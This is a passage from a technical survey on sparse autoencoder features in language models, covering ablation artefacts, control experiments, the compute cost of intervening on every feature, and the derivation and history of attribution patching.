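$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

Here $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$. If both features have an activation of $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their components along $u$ cancel and they sum to $a\,v$. The reconstruction is perfect either way, and TopK training limits only the number of active features, not the size of their activations. The training objective doesn't favour any particular $u$, so different seeds lead to different pairs.

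With $a = 10$ and $\theta = 80°$, each feature has an activation of 28.8. Ablating one of them breaks the cancellation:

| Features ablated | Change along PC1 | Sideways change | Total length of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 28.4 | 28.8 |
| Both | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Removing one feature changes the activation almost three times as much as removing both. The effect of removing one comes mainly from the sideways part, which never appears in the stream while both features are present.

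Real SAEs divide this role among more features. Delisle and Tan found between 38 and 106 of these "tiles" in each model. To check the mechanism, they took each of the 50 most important features and subtracted only the part perpendicular to PC1, leaving PC1 intact. In GPT-2, this reproduced 97.5% of the total increase in loss. Ablating features together also raised loss by less than the sum of the increases from ablating them separately, the opposite of what redundancy would produce. Removing 455 PC1-related features at once raised GPT-2's loss by 2.4 nats per token, whereas the increases from ablating the top 50 one at a time added up to 4.8.

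The simplest remedy is to leave the SAE unchanged and drop from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is at least 0.01. In GPT-2, this excludes 2.3% of the features. Of the 50 most important features that remain, 77.5% recur in another run, compared with 5.5% of the top 50 before the exclusion. The average effect of the top 50 also falls from 0.097 nats to 0.013. However, the rule also excludes any feature that represents PC1 on its own. Some of the SAEs had one or two such features, and these recurred in every run.

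Researchers can also retrain the SAE. Subtracting PC1 from the activations before training and adding it back to the reconstruction raised the recurrence rate in GPT-2 to 73%. Another option is to penalise large activations. In the example above, the sideways pair needs a total activation of 57.6 while a single aligned feature needs 10, so a penalty favours the aligned feature. With a suitable penalty, 94.9% of the top 50 recurred and the reconstruction was about as accurate as before.

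Not every SAE has this problem. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where PC1 is less dominant, 87% and 92% of the top features recurred without correction. SAEs with the older training objective, which penalises total feature activation, reached 95% or more in every model Delisle and Tan tested.

Ablating a feature from an SAE's reconstruction can damage the output even if the feature doesn't recur, but that damage doesn't show that the feature represents an important concept. A gradient-based ranking doesn't solve this problem. When Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's features by gradient times activation, only 12.5% of the top 50 recurred. A proxy could therefore agree closely with ablation while both rank the same uninformative features highest.

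### Activations the model never produces

Ablating a single tile gives the rest of the model an activation unlike any the model produces on its own. Other interventions can do the same, and the output then partly reflects how the model handles unfamiliar input.

Most features are zero on most tokens, but zero can be an unusual value at a token where the feature would normally be active and every other feature keeps its value. Delisle and Tan tried a milder edit, replacing each active feature's activation with a different positive value that the same feature had taken elsewhere. When they ranked GPT-2's features this way, 83% of the top 50 recurred, without any correction for PC1. In Pythia-1.4B only 27.5% did, so more natural values help but are not always enough. The edits were also smaller, which may explain part of the improvement.

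When steering, Danilov and colleagues added or subtracted twice a feature's highest recorded activation at every token, so that the effects would be easy to see. They acknowledge that this takes the model outside its normal range, and they draw conclusions from the kind of effect and its consistency, not its size.

Some methods learn which direction to edit. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) starts with two prompts with different answers. It trains a direction so that copying the activation's component along that direction from the first prompt into the second makes the model give the first prompt's answer. These learned edits often change the output more than copying the entire activation does. This is strange because the entire activation includes the part that DAS selects. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen.

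Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two prompts' activations and $w$ the gradient of the metric. Copying along a direction $d$ of length one moves the activation by $(d \cdot \Delta)\,d$. To a first approximation, this changes the metric by

$$(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

In their two-dimensional example, $\Delta = (1, 0)$, so the prompts differ only in the first coordinate, but $w = (1, 1)$, so the output responds to both coordinates.

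| Part copied | Movement of the activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |

Copying along the halfway direction has a larger effect because it also changes the second coordinate, which is the same in both prompts. If the gradient were $(0, 1)$, the difference between the prompts would not affect the output. Copying the whole activation would then correctly give an effect of zero, but copying along the halfway direction would still give 0.5.

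Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of an activation's parts add up to the effect of the whole activation when the parts are at right angles to one another. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. Training that rewards a larger effect will tend to find such a part. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained in the standard way at the last layer changed the output three times as much as the whole activation did. Across fourteen models, training the direction to match the whole activation's effect, with everything else the same, brought the direction's effect close to that of the whole activation.

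An SAE's decoder directions are less prone to this problem because they aren't trained to produce large effects on a task. Choosing the feature with the largest steering effect out of thousands could still favour directions that have it. The effect of copying the whole activation is a useful reference, and it needs to be measured only once for each pair of prompts, however many features are tested. It isn't a strict upper limit, since copying the activations of two words in Pythia-410m changed the output by about 120% of the effect of switching the whole prompt. But if a single feature's effect is well above the reference, some of that effect probably comes from the edit itself.

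### Controls

If ablating a feature changes the output, removing another vector of the same size might have changed it just as much, so a controlled experiment compares the two effects.

Cho and colleagues built such controls for their single-word features. They ablated each feature wherever it was active in a sample of web text and recorded the average change in the logit of its word. For comparison, they ablated other features from the same SAE whose average activation, when active, was within a factor of two of the single-word feature's. Ablating the single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than ablating the controls in 178 of the 208 layers tested, which spanned seven combinations of model and SAE.

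A statistically significant effect can still be tiny. With GemmaScope SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the effect was significant in all 26 layers, but the median single-word feature lowered its word's logit by only 0.0024, which reduces the word's odds by about 0.25%. With LlamaScope SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, the median was 0.37, a reduction in odds of about 31%.

The controls may also be too weak. A control feature can match the tested feature's average activation but be inactive at the tokens used in the test, so ablating it there changes nothing. The controls' median effect was close to zero in every configuration, which fits this explanation as well as the intended one. A stricter control would be about as active as the tested feature at the same tokens.

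The way Cho and colleagues picked the features could also mislead. They looked for decoder directions close to a word's embedding, the vector that represents the word at the model's input. Removing such a direction might lower the word's logit whatever the feature does, so they added controls with decoder directions as close to the same embedding as they could find. The single-word features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine layers. But in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, removing them lowered the logit by 1.91 on average, and removing the controls lowered it by 1.32, so most of the effect there could come from the direction alone. Close matches were rare, so the test only partly removes the concern.

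Noël applied Cho and colleagues' published criteria for single-word features to layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found only 41–44% as many features as they had reported. The reason is unknown. The discrepancy concerns how common these features are, and Noël found no grounds to dispute the ablation results.

Another baseline is an untrained dictionary. Noël found that features from trained SAEs had 2.1 to 2.3 times as much effect per unit of edit length as those from a random dictionary. Noël then used a harder control, an SAE whose encoder was trained but whose decoder directions were held close to their random starting values. Features from fully trained SAEs had only 1.19 times as much effect as features from this control, with an interval of 1.02 to 1.39. Training therefore produces most of the gap between trained and random features even when the decoder directions can barely change.

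The natural control for steering with a feature is steering with a random direction of the same length. Danilov and colleagues kept a feature only if a language model judged that steering with it had a consistent effect on the text. They then tested 50 random directions at each of three layers in the same way, and 72%, 60% and 40% passed. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a feature does anything a random direction would not. The kind of effect was more informative. Between 69% and 85% of the random directions that passed had effects with no clear common theme across different types of prompt, compared with 21–26% of the real features. A few of the real features made a role-played character start behaving like an AI assistant, but none of the random directions did.

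## What it costs to intervene on every feature

Testing a feature at extra positions, with reworded prompts and against control directions makes an intervention result easier to trust, but each addition requires more runs of the model. The number of runs is a product of several factors, so it grows quickly when a researcher tests every feature.

### The factors in the cost

Take one forward pass over a prompt as the unit of cost. Testing the features of one layer one at a time then costs

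$$C = k \times T \times P \times S \times (1 + g + j)$$

Here $k$ is the average number of features active on a token, $T$ is the number of positions, $P$ is the number of prompts and $S$ is the number of intervention settings. Their product is the number of edited runs. Each run needs one pass over the prompt, plus $g$ for any text the model generates afterwards and $j$ for judging the result. (The unedited runs add only one pass per prompt.)

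The formula uses $k$ instead of the dictionary size because ablating an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Ablating to the average does change inactive features, and steering can turn on any feature, so for these edits the formula uses the dictionary size instead. Activation patching needs a run for every feature whose activation differs between the two prompts. A researcher can use fewer runs by editing a feature at all its positions at once, but the result doesn't show where the feature mattered.

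A single ablation has $S = 1$, patching in both directions has $S = 2$, and steering usually needs several strengths.

If the effect metric is a logit difference, $g$ and $j$ are practically zero. Generating text takes more compute. Software normally stores the attention layers' intermediate results for the tokens already processed in a *key–value cache*. Each new token takes about as much compute as one more prompt token, so a 200-token answer to a 100-token prompt takes roughly as much compute as 3 passes over the prompt, including processing the prompt itself. Without the cache, as *MAPLE* (2025) describes, the model processes the entire text again for each new token, and the same answer takes as much compute as about 399 passes.

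Even coarse experiments take a lot of compute when the model writes long answers. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) patched the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer, and let the model generate up to 4,096 tokens after each patch. For a 36-layer model, that is 108 patches and up to about 442,000 generated tokens per prompt.

### Ablating every active feature

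Suppose 200 features are active on each of a prompt's 100 tokens. Ablating each feature separately at each token takes 200 × 100 = 20,000 runs per prompt, or 20 million runs for 1,000 prompts.

A gradient estimate needs one forward and one backward pass per prompt. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, the estimate takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes per prompt and 3,000 in all, about 6,700 times fewer than intervening on every feature. This ratio is $kT/3$, so it grows with prompt length but not with the number of prompts. If a backward pass takes only as much compute as one forward pass, the ratio is 10,000.

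These inputs are illustrative round numbers, but they are realistic. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*, with targets of 10 to 150 active features per token. SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet averaged fewer than 300.

| Active features per token | Example | Runs for 1,000 prompts | Ratio to gradient cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | sparsest Gemma Scope 2 SAEs | 1 million | 330 |
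| 150 | densest Gemma Scope 2 SAEs | 15 million | 5,000 |
| 200 | worked example | 20 million | 6,700 |
| 300 | upper limit for Claude 3 Sonnet | 30 million | 10,000 |

These figures are for one layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used SAEs on all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, with about 100 features active per token in each layer. The number of features that differed between the original prompt and its altered version ranged from 10,700 to 31,100 per example. With 1,000 examples per task, patching each feature separately would have taken 11 to 31 million runs per task. The study instead used gradients averaged over several points, which multiplies the gradient computation by the number of points.

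The gap is also large for attention heads. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, considers patching every head of GPT-2 XL at each of 100 positions. The model has about 1,200 heads, so this takes 120,000 forward passes, while the gradient method takes the equivalent of about 4. Nanda adds that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, and then patch only the important heads at individual positions.

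### Steering and the cost of judging text

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, looked for the smallest steering strength at which a feature raises a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. For each layer they studied in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they tested 300 features at eight non-zero strengths on 100 safety-related prompts:

$$300 \times 8 \times 100 = 240{,}000 \text{ completions}$$

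Applying the same procedure to all 131,072 features in the dictionary would take about 105 million completions, 437 times as many. Researchers could score those completions for behaviours other than refusal, but they would have to repeat the procedure for any behaviour that needs different prompts.

To choose the 300 features, Khan and colleagues compared how often each feature was active on safety-related prompts and on neutral text. They then checked that each selected feature shifted the model's output at all, which all 300 did. The other 130,772 features received no steering test, so the study would miss a feature that can cause refusals but is rarely active on such prompts. (The study also found that the SAE's decoder weights partly predict the strength a feature needs, which could make future sweeps smaller.)

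The text also needs judging. Khan and colleagues counted refusals with a keyword classifier, which takes almost no compute but detects only 57.5% of refusals. A language model would probably judge better, but if it has ten times as many parameters as the model under test, reading each prompt and completion takes about ten times as much compute as producing the completion did.

Khan and colleagues discarded about 24% of the outputs at layer 20 of the Gemma models because steering had made them degenerate. One of their tests for degeneracy measures how improbable the text is under the unsteered model, which adds another pass per completion.

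### Combinations of features

Single-feature tests can't show how features work together, as when either of two features is enough to produce a behaviour. Testing for such interactions directly requires ablating features in combination, and $n$ features form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $2^n$ subsets.

| Features | Pairs | Triples | All sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1 million |
| 200 | 19,900 | 1.3 million | $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ |
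| 20,000 | 200 million | 1.3 trillion | more than $10^{6000}$ |

The middle row corresponds to a single token in the worked example, and the last row to a single prompt. A first-order gradient estimate doesn't solve this problem, because its estimate for a set of features in one layer is the sum of the separate estimates, which leaves out any interactions between the features.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested triples of features in Geneformer, a transformer that processes a cell's genes instead of text. Three features can be ablated in seven combinations (each alone, each pair, and all three), so testing 8 triples on 200 cells took 11,200 ablated runs and 6.5 hours. The 4,065 features that Kendiukhov studied in one layer form 11.2 billion triples.

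When three features from the same biological pathway were ablated together, their joint effect on later features averaged 59% of the sum of their separate effects. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, but features that compensate for one another would normally give a figure above 100%. The features in each triple came from layers 0, 5 and 11, so the earlier ones may instead act partly through the later ones, making the effects of the ablations overlap. In either case, adding up the separate effects would have overestimated the average joint effect.

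A greedy search avoids testing every set. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) narrows the 384 attention heads of Pythia-410M to 48 candidates, then builds a set of up to 12 by adding the most useful remaining head at each step. This requires at most 510 comparisons, whereas 48 heads form about 70 billion sets of 12. But a greedy search can overlook two heads that matter only in combination.

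### What lowers the cost

Sparsity gives one of the largest reductions in the number of runs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) calculates that patching every MLP neuron of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla at each position of a 1,024-token prompt would take 2.7 billion runs. The paper cites SAEs with 10–20 active features per token for a layer of 500 neurons, which would cut the number of runs by a factor of 20 to 50.

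*Batching* means running many edited copies of a prompt at once. The hardware loads the model's weights once for the whole batch instead of once per copy, so the work finishes sooner, although the number of operations stays the same. Memory limits the size of the batch.

Caching removes some of the computation. An edit doesn't affect earlier layers, so a researcher can store their output and start each run at the edited layer. For an edit halfway through the model, this saves half of each run. Earlier tokens also can't depend on later ones, so if an edit affects only the last token, one pass over the rest of the prompt can serve every intervention. Edits near the start of the prompt benefit much less.

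Kendiukhov reports that caching cut one experiment from about 20 days to 17.7 hours, a factor of 27. The edits were at layer 5 of 18, so starting there skips only about a third of each run. Even if every ablation had previously needed its own unedited run, skipping that run and the earlier layers would make the experiment only three times faster. Most of the reported speedup must therefore come from avoiding other repeated work.

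Researchers can also ablate features in groups. Suppose that they divide the 20,000 active features in the worked example into 200 blocks of 100 and ablate each block as a whole. If five blocks have a sizeable effect, testing the features in those blocks takes another 500 runs, for a total of 700. In a second method that Kramár and colleagues describe, each run patches a random subset. A feature's estimated effect is then

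$$\hat{I}_i = (\text{average effect of subsets with } i) - (\text{average effect of subsets without } i)$$

Every run provides some information about every feature, and different runs can use different prompts, so this method suits large prompt sets better than fixed blocks do. Both methods assume feature effects roughly add up. Two strong features with opposite effects can cancel within a block, and the researcher may then never test either one.

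The compute needed for a run is roughly proportional to the model's number of parameters. Geneformer has 316 million, so running it takes about 1/220 as much compute as running a 70-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens.

### What exact testing can cover

Many exact tests are affordable. Assume 2 operations per parameter and token, and a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second. With 200 active features on each of 100 tokens and no caching, the times are:

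| Test | 2-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate all active features, 1 prompt | 80 seconds | 47 minutes |
| Ablate all active features, 1,000 prompts | 22 hours | 32 days |
| Gradient estimate, 1,000 prompts | 12 seconds | 7 minutes |

Testing every active feature on one prompt is therefore practical even in a large model, and a small model allows much more testing. Testing only a shortlist of features also keeps the computation manageable. Guo and colleagues computed gradients for 1,755 evaluation prompts but ran single-feature ablations for only 756 combinations of feature and task, across four models. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports a smaller test on Pythia-410M. Of 71 selected features, 57 were active on the evaluation texts, so the test needed 303 ablations.

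Kendiukhov ablated all 4,065 features that were active often enough in one layer of Geneformer, testing each in 20 cells on a single laptop GPU. An earlier study traced only 30 features, all with known biological annotations, but gathered more evidence about each by using 200 cells and measuring effects in 12 later layers instead of 3. Kendiukhov found that 8 of the 20 features with the most downstream effects had no annotation, so the earlier study's selection rule would have excluded them. Because 46% of all the features lacked an annotation, this result doesn't suggest that unannotated features are especially important.

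The computation required also limits studies that check faster methods against exact effects. Kramár and colleagues often used a single pair of prompts for this reason, and they warn that their results may not generalise to other prompts.

Testing a whole dictionary is impractical for a large model. Templeton and colleagues trained an SAE with 34 million features, about 65% of which were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Ablating each of the remaining 12 million or so at only ten tokens would take nearly 120 million runs of the model, and researchers would first have to find text that activates each feature.

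Intervening on every feature also takes too much compute when the prompt set is broad. With a million prompts, the worked example requires 20 billion runs, which would take the 70-billion-parameter model almost 90 years on the assumed processor. The gradient estimate would take about five days.

The exact effects may change whenever the weights do, so repeating the checks during training multiplies the computing time again. Running the 1,000-prompt test at 100 checkpoints would take almost nine years for the larger model, or about 12 hours with gradients. Li and Subramani followed the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B through its pretraining, using gradient-based scores to select the important components at each checkpoint.

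## Attribution patching: one gradient for all features

The gradient estimates in these comparisons come from *attribution patching*, which replaces each rerun of the model with a linear approximation. It gives every feature an *attribution*, an estimate of the effect of ablating or patching that feature.

### The first-order estimate

Editing one feature adds $(f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$ to the activation $x$. Write $m(x)$ for the effect metric that the rest of the model computes from $x$, and $g$ for the gradient of $m$ at the unedited activation. By a first-order Taylor expansion, adding a small vector $\delta$ gives

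$$m(x + \delta) \approx m(x) + g \cdot \delta$$

Putting the edit in place of $\delta$ and subtracting $m(x)$ leaves the estimated effect:

$$\text{attribution}_i = (f_i' - f_i)\,(d_i \cdot g)$$

The first factor is the distance the edit moves the feature. The second is the slope, the rate at which the metric changes as the feature activation grows. For ablation to zero, $f_i' = 0$, so the attribution is

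$$-f_i\,(d_i \cdot g)$$

For activation patching, $f_i'$ is the feature's value on the contrasting prompt:

$$(f_i^{\mathrm{patch}} - f_i)\,(d_i \cdot g)$$

Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 and a slope of 0.5. Its attribution for ablation is −2.0. If its activation on the contrasting prompt is 1, its attribution for patching is −1.5. Another feature with an activation of 30 but a slope of 0.01 gets only −0.3 for ablation, so a very active feature can have a small attribution. (Some papers, including Templeton and colleagues, leave out the minus sign for ablation, so that a positive number means the feature supports the answer.)

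Guo and colleagues prove that recorded activations determine neither attributions nor exact effects, so computing $g$ requires access to the model.

### A worked example with curvature

The estimate would be exact if the metric were a straight-line function of the feature. Suppose instead that a feature with activation $z$ affects the metric through

$$M(z) = z - 0.1z^2$$

The slope at $z$ is $1 - 0.2z$. At $z = 1$ it is 0.8, so the attribution for ablation is $(0 - 1) \times 0.8 = -0.8$. The exact effect is $M(0) - M(1) = 0 - 0.9 = -0.9$. The estimate is too small in magnitude because it uses only the slope at $z = 1$, and the slope rises from 0.8 to 1 as $z$ falls to zero.

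| Feature activation | Slope | Attribution | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | −0.098 | −0.099 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −1.2 | −2.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |

The error here is $0.1z^2$, so doubling the activation quadruples it. In the last row the curve is flat, so the feature with the largest effect gets an attribution of zero. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error in real models into a quadratic part like this one and a smaller remainder. Corrections exist for the quadratic part.

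The estimate also depends on where the researcher takes the gradient. If the researcher starts from $z = 0$ and patches in a value of 1, the slope is 1 and the attribution is +1.0. The exact effect is +0.9, the same size as when ablating from $z = 1$, but now the estimate is too large. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses two versions of the estimate, one with the gradient from the original prompt and one with the gradient from a corrupted prompt.

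### The algorithm, pass by pass

For activation patching, the procedure is:

1. Run the model forward on the contrasting prompt and store $f_i^{\mathrm{patch}}$ for every feature at every position.
2. Run it forward on the original prompt, store every $f_i$, and compute the metric.
3. Run a backward pass from the metric to the layer with the SAE, and store $g$ at every position.
4. For each feature at each position, multiply the difference in activation by $d_i \cdot g$.

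Ablation skips the first step.

One backward pass is enough because $g$ is the same for every feature. Feature $i$ affects the activation only by adding $f_i d_i$ to it, so by the chain rule its slope is $d_i \cdot g$. These dot products take little compute. With 200 active features and a residual stream of 2,000 dimensions, they require 400,000 multiplications per token, compared with about 2 billion for a forward pass through a 2-billion-parameter model.

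Each position has its own $g$. The metric usually depends on the logits at the last token, but the backward pass reaches earlier tokens through the attention layers. The gradient at the word "Bryant" therefore includes the influence that later layers carry from that word to the end of the prompt.

Marks and colleagues write the SAE's features and error term into the model's computation, so that the software calculates their gradients automatically. They compute the error term by subtracting the reconstruction from the activation, then treat it as a constant when calculating gradients. Otherwise, raising a feature would raise the reconstruction and lower the error term by the same amount, so their sum would never change and every feature's gradient would be zero. On its own, treating the error term as a constant would distort the gradients reaching earlier layers, so they also copy the gradient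 past the SAE unchanged. A simpler alternative is to run the unmodified model, store $g$, and take the dot products afterwards.

Attributions within one layer add up. Summing over all features at a position, and treating the error term as one more component, gives

$$\sum_i (f_i^{\mathrm{patch}} - f_i)(d_i \cdot g) + (\varepsilon^{\mathrm{patch}} - \varepsilon) \cdot g = (x^{\mathrm{patch}} - x) \cdot g$$

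The right-hand side is the attribution of the whole activation, so a researcher can see how much of the estimated effect comes from the SAE's features and how much from the error term. Nanda points out that attributions can be added within a layer but not across layers, because later activations depend on earlier ones.

### From pruning to interpretability

The formula is older than language models. In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, proposed measuring the relevance of each unit in a neural network, both to understand the network and to remove the units it could do without. As Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, explain, a unit's relevance is the error without the unit minus the error with it. To avoid removing every unit in turn, Mozer and Smolensky multiplied each unit's output by a gate $\alpha$, which is 1 when the unit works normally and 0 when it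 is absent, and used the derivative with respect to the gate. If $o$ is the unit's output and $E$ the error, the chain rule gives, at $\alpha = 1$,

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha} = o\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial o}$$

This is activation times gradient, which is the attribution for ablation with the opposite sign. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) similarly gives each component a variable that moves it from its value on one prompt to its value on another, and defines the attribution as the slope when that variable is zero.

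Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, derived the score from a Taylor expansion so they could shrink image classifiers. Their version was the absolute value of activation times gradient. One of their networks had 4,224 feature maps (the grids of values its layers produce), and measuring the importance of each exactly would have required removing it and evaluating the network on the training data.

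An earlier pruning method, Optimal Brain Damage, left out this first-order term because the gradient of the loss averages out to nearly zero in a trained network. Molchanov and colleagues pointed out that the term still varies from example to example, so they took its absolute value before averaging. Kramár and colleagues do the same for language models, so that positive effects on some prompts don't cancel negative effects on others, but the averaged score then no longer shows whether a component helps or hurts. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, a later paper by Molchanov et al. on image networks, reports a correlation above 93% between scores of this kind and a reliable estimate of true importance.

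Nanda developed attribution patching for language models at Anthropic in early 2022, after Chris Olah suggested looking at gradient-based approximations. The method was new in using a pair of prompts. Nanda tested it on GPT-2 Small with sentences about two names, like those Makelov and colleagues used. The estimates were close to the exact effects for the outputs of attention heads and of most layers, but poor for the first MLP layer and for the whole residual stream at a position.

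Nanda attributes part of this to *layer normalisation*, a step that rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer processes it. The rescaling is nearly linear for a small change, such as replacing one head's output, but not for replacing the entire stream. By this reasoning, the method should work fairly well for SAE features, since each one usually makes up only a small part of the stream.

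Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to find candidates, which researchers should then patch exactly. For this purpose, missing an important component is worse than overrating an unimportant one, because exact patching will reveal that a candidate was overrated, but researchers won't patch a component that never became a candidate.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues brought the method to SAE features. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at each layer of Pythia-70M, and computed an attribution for every feature and error term at every position. A *sparse feature circuit* consists of the features and error terms whose attributions exceed a chosen threshold, together with the connections between them. They estimated the importance of each connection with gradients as well. (That is a separate approximation. Syed, Rager and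 Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, had found only a weak match between estimated and exact effects for connections, with an $R^2$ of 0.27.)

Marks and colleagues compared each feature's estimated effect with its exact effect on 30 sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". The estimates were generally good, though sometimes too small. They were less accurate in the first MLP layer and in the residual stream of early layers, where a single gradient underestimated the effects. Nanda had also found the first MLP layer difficult, in a different model and with a different kind of component.

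Marks and colleagues therefore used *integrated gradients*, a method that averages the gradient over several points between the two values:

$$(f_i^{\mathrm{patch}} - f_i) \times \text{average slope over } N \text{ points between } f_i^{\mathrm{patch}} \text{ and } f_i$$

They used $N = 10$. With their spacing, the points for ablation in the worked example are $z = 0, 0.1, \dots, 0.9$. The average slope at these points is 0.91, so the estimate is −0.91, much closer to the exact −0.9 than the single gradient's −0.8. The estimates also improved significantly on the real model.

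Integrated gradients takes more compute than a single gradient. All the features in one layer can move along the path together, but features in different layers can't, because moving the earlier ones changes the later ones. The extra computation therefore grows with both the number of points on the path and the number of successive stages in the model. This was practical for Marks and colleagues because Pythia-70M is small. They selected their circuits with integrated gradients, so the quality of those circuits is only indirect evidence for the single-gradient method.

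They tested the circuits by intervening. They set every node outside the circuit $C$ to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the average metric with only the circuit intact, and $m(\emptyset)$ is the average with every node replaced. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's performance. They left out the first two layers, where features tend to respond to specific words that may not appear in the test sentences. On average, fewer than 100 nodes were enough for most of the performance. But the circuit they labeled by hand for the "athlete" sentences had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. They had used a high threshold to keep that circuit small enough to label. Faithfulness measures the circuit as a whole, so it can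 be high even if some individual attributions are wrong.

In a second experiment, which used attributions with a baseline of zero, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people's professions from biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They then ablated the features with high attributions that a person judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the rate at which its output matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 93.0% for profession. The attributions had therefore identified features that drove the classifier's use of gender, even though nobody had checked each feature separately beforehand.

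### A test on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues ran an early test on a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet, using two prompts and the 1-million-feature SAE on its middle layer. For each prompt, they computed the attribution of every active feature and then ablated each feature, one position at a time.

The first prompt was 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels', and the metric was the logit of "sad" minus the logit of "happy". The same two features ranked highest by attribution and by ablation. One is active when someone expresses a need to be alone, and the other is active on expressions of sadness. Ranking by average activation was less useful. After the researchers set aside features that were active on the start-of-text token, the top feature was the same, but the next two responded to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to "alone".

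The second was the Kobe Bryant prompt about Sacramento and Albany. The top five features by attribution were also the top five by ablation, in a different order. They represent Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature was the 97th.

| Ranking method | Its top ten also in the ablation top ten | Correlation with ablation effects |
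|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 8 | about 0.81 |
| Feature activation | 3 | 0.12 |

The overlap is for the Kobe Bryant prompt, and the correlations cover both prompts. If 0.81 is an ordinary linear correlation, the attributions account for about two thirds of the variance in the ablation effects. That is enough for a shortlist, but individual estimates could still be far off. Part of the gap between the two correlations may arise because feature activations are never negative, while ablation can raise or lower the metric, so activations can't distinguish features that support the answer from those that oppose it.

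Templeton and colleagues call the Kobe Bryant prompt "a somewhat cherry-picked example". On some other prompts, both attribution and ablation mostly found features tied to the input words or to the output, with no interesting steps in between. They suspect that most of the relevant computation on those prompts happens before or after the middle layer. The example is therefore limited evidence of how often features reveal a chain of reasoning. The choice of prompt matters less for the agreement between attribution and ablation, but two prompts are too few to show how much that agreement varies.

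### What an attribution depends on

An attribution estimates a feature's effect on one output for one prompt. Templeton and colleagues showed that the prompt matters by asking for the biggest rival of Kobe Bryant's team, with "Boston" as the expected answer. The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest ablation effects, followed by features for rivalries and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as one would expect, since the answer no longer depends on the state.

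The choice of answers matters as much. The gradient of a difference between two logits is the difference between their gradients, so the attribution for "Sacramento" minus "Albany" is the attribution for "Sacramento" minus the one for "Albany". With invented numbers for ablation:

| | California feature | Capitals feature |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on "Sacramento" | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Effect on "Albany" | +0.3 | −1.2 |
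| Effect on "the" | 0 | +0.4 |
| "Sacramento" minus "Albany" | −1.8 | 0 |
| "Sacramento" minus "the" | −1.5 | −1.6 |

The capitals feature has no attribution when the baseline is another capital, but ranks first when the baseline is an ordinary word, because only the second comparison shows why the model names a city at all. To compare several answers, a researcher can run one backward pass for each and subtract the results to get every pairwise difference. Templeton and colleagues also allow the average logit over the vocabulary as a baseline, which avoids picking a single alternative.

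Using a probability as the metric can hide large effects. Suppose the model chooses between two answers and gives the right one a probability of 0.99, a lead of about 4.6 logits. A feature that accounts for the whole lead has an attribution of −4.6 on the logit difference. Its attribution on the probability is only about −0.05, because the slope there is $0.99 \times 0.01$ per logit, although ablating the feature would lower the probability by 0.49. Nanda recommends the logit difference when there are two possible answers.

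The metric can be an activation inside the model instead of an output. *Multimodal Model Diffing* uses the activation along one feature's decoder direction as the metric, then uses the gradients to score how much each earlier attention head contributes to that feature.

To rank features for a behaviour rather than a single prompt, a researcher must combine attributions from many prompts. When the sentences follow a template, Marks and colleagues average each feature's attributions separately at each position, because a given position, such as the third word, plays the same role in every sentence. For ordinary text, where positions don't correspond, they sum a feature's attributions over all positions in each text and then average over the texts. The sum loses information about where the feature mattered, and a feature that helps at one token and hurts at another can have a total near zero.

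## Errors of the gradient estimate and how they are corrected

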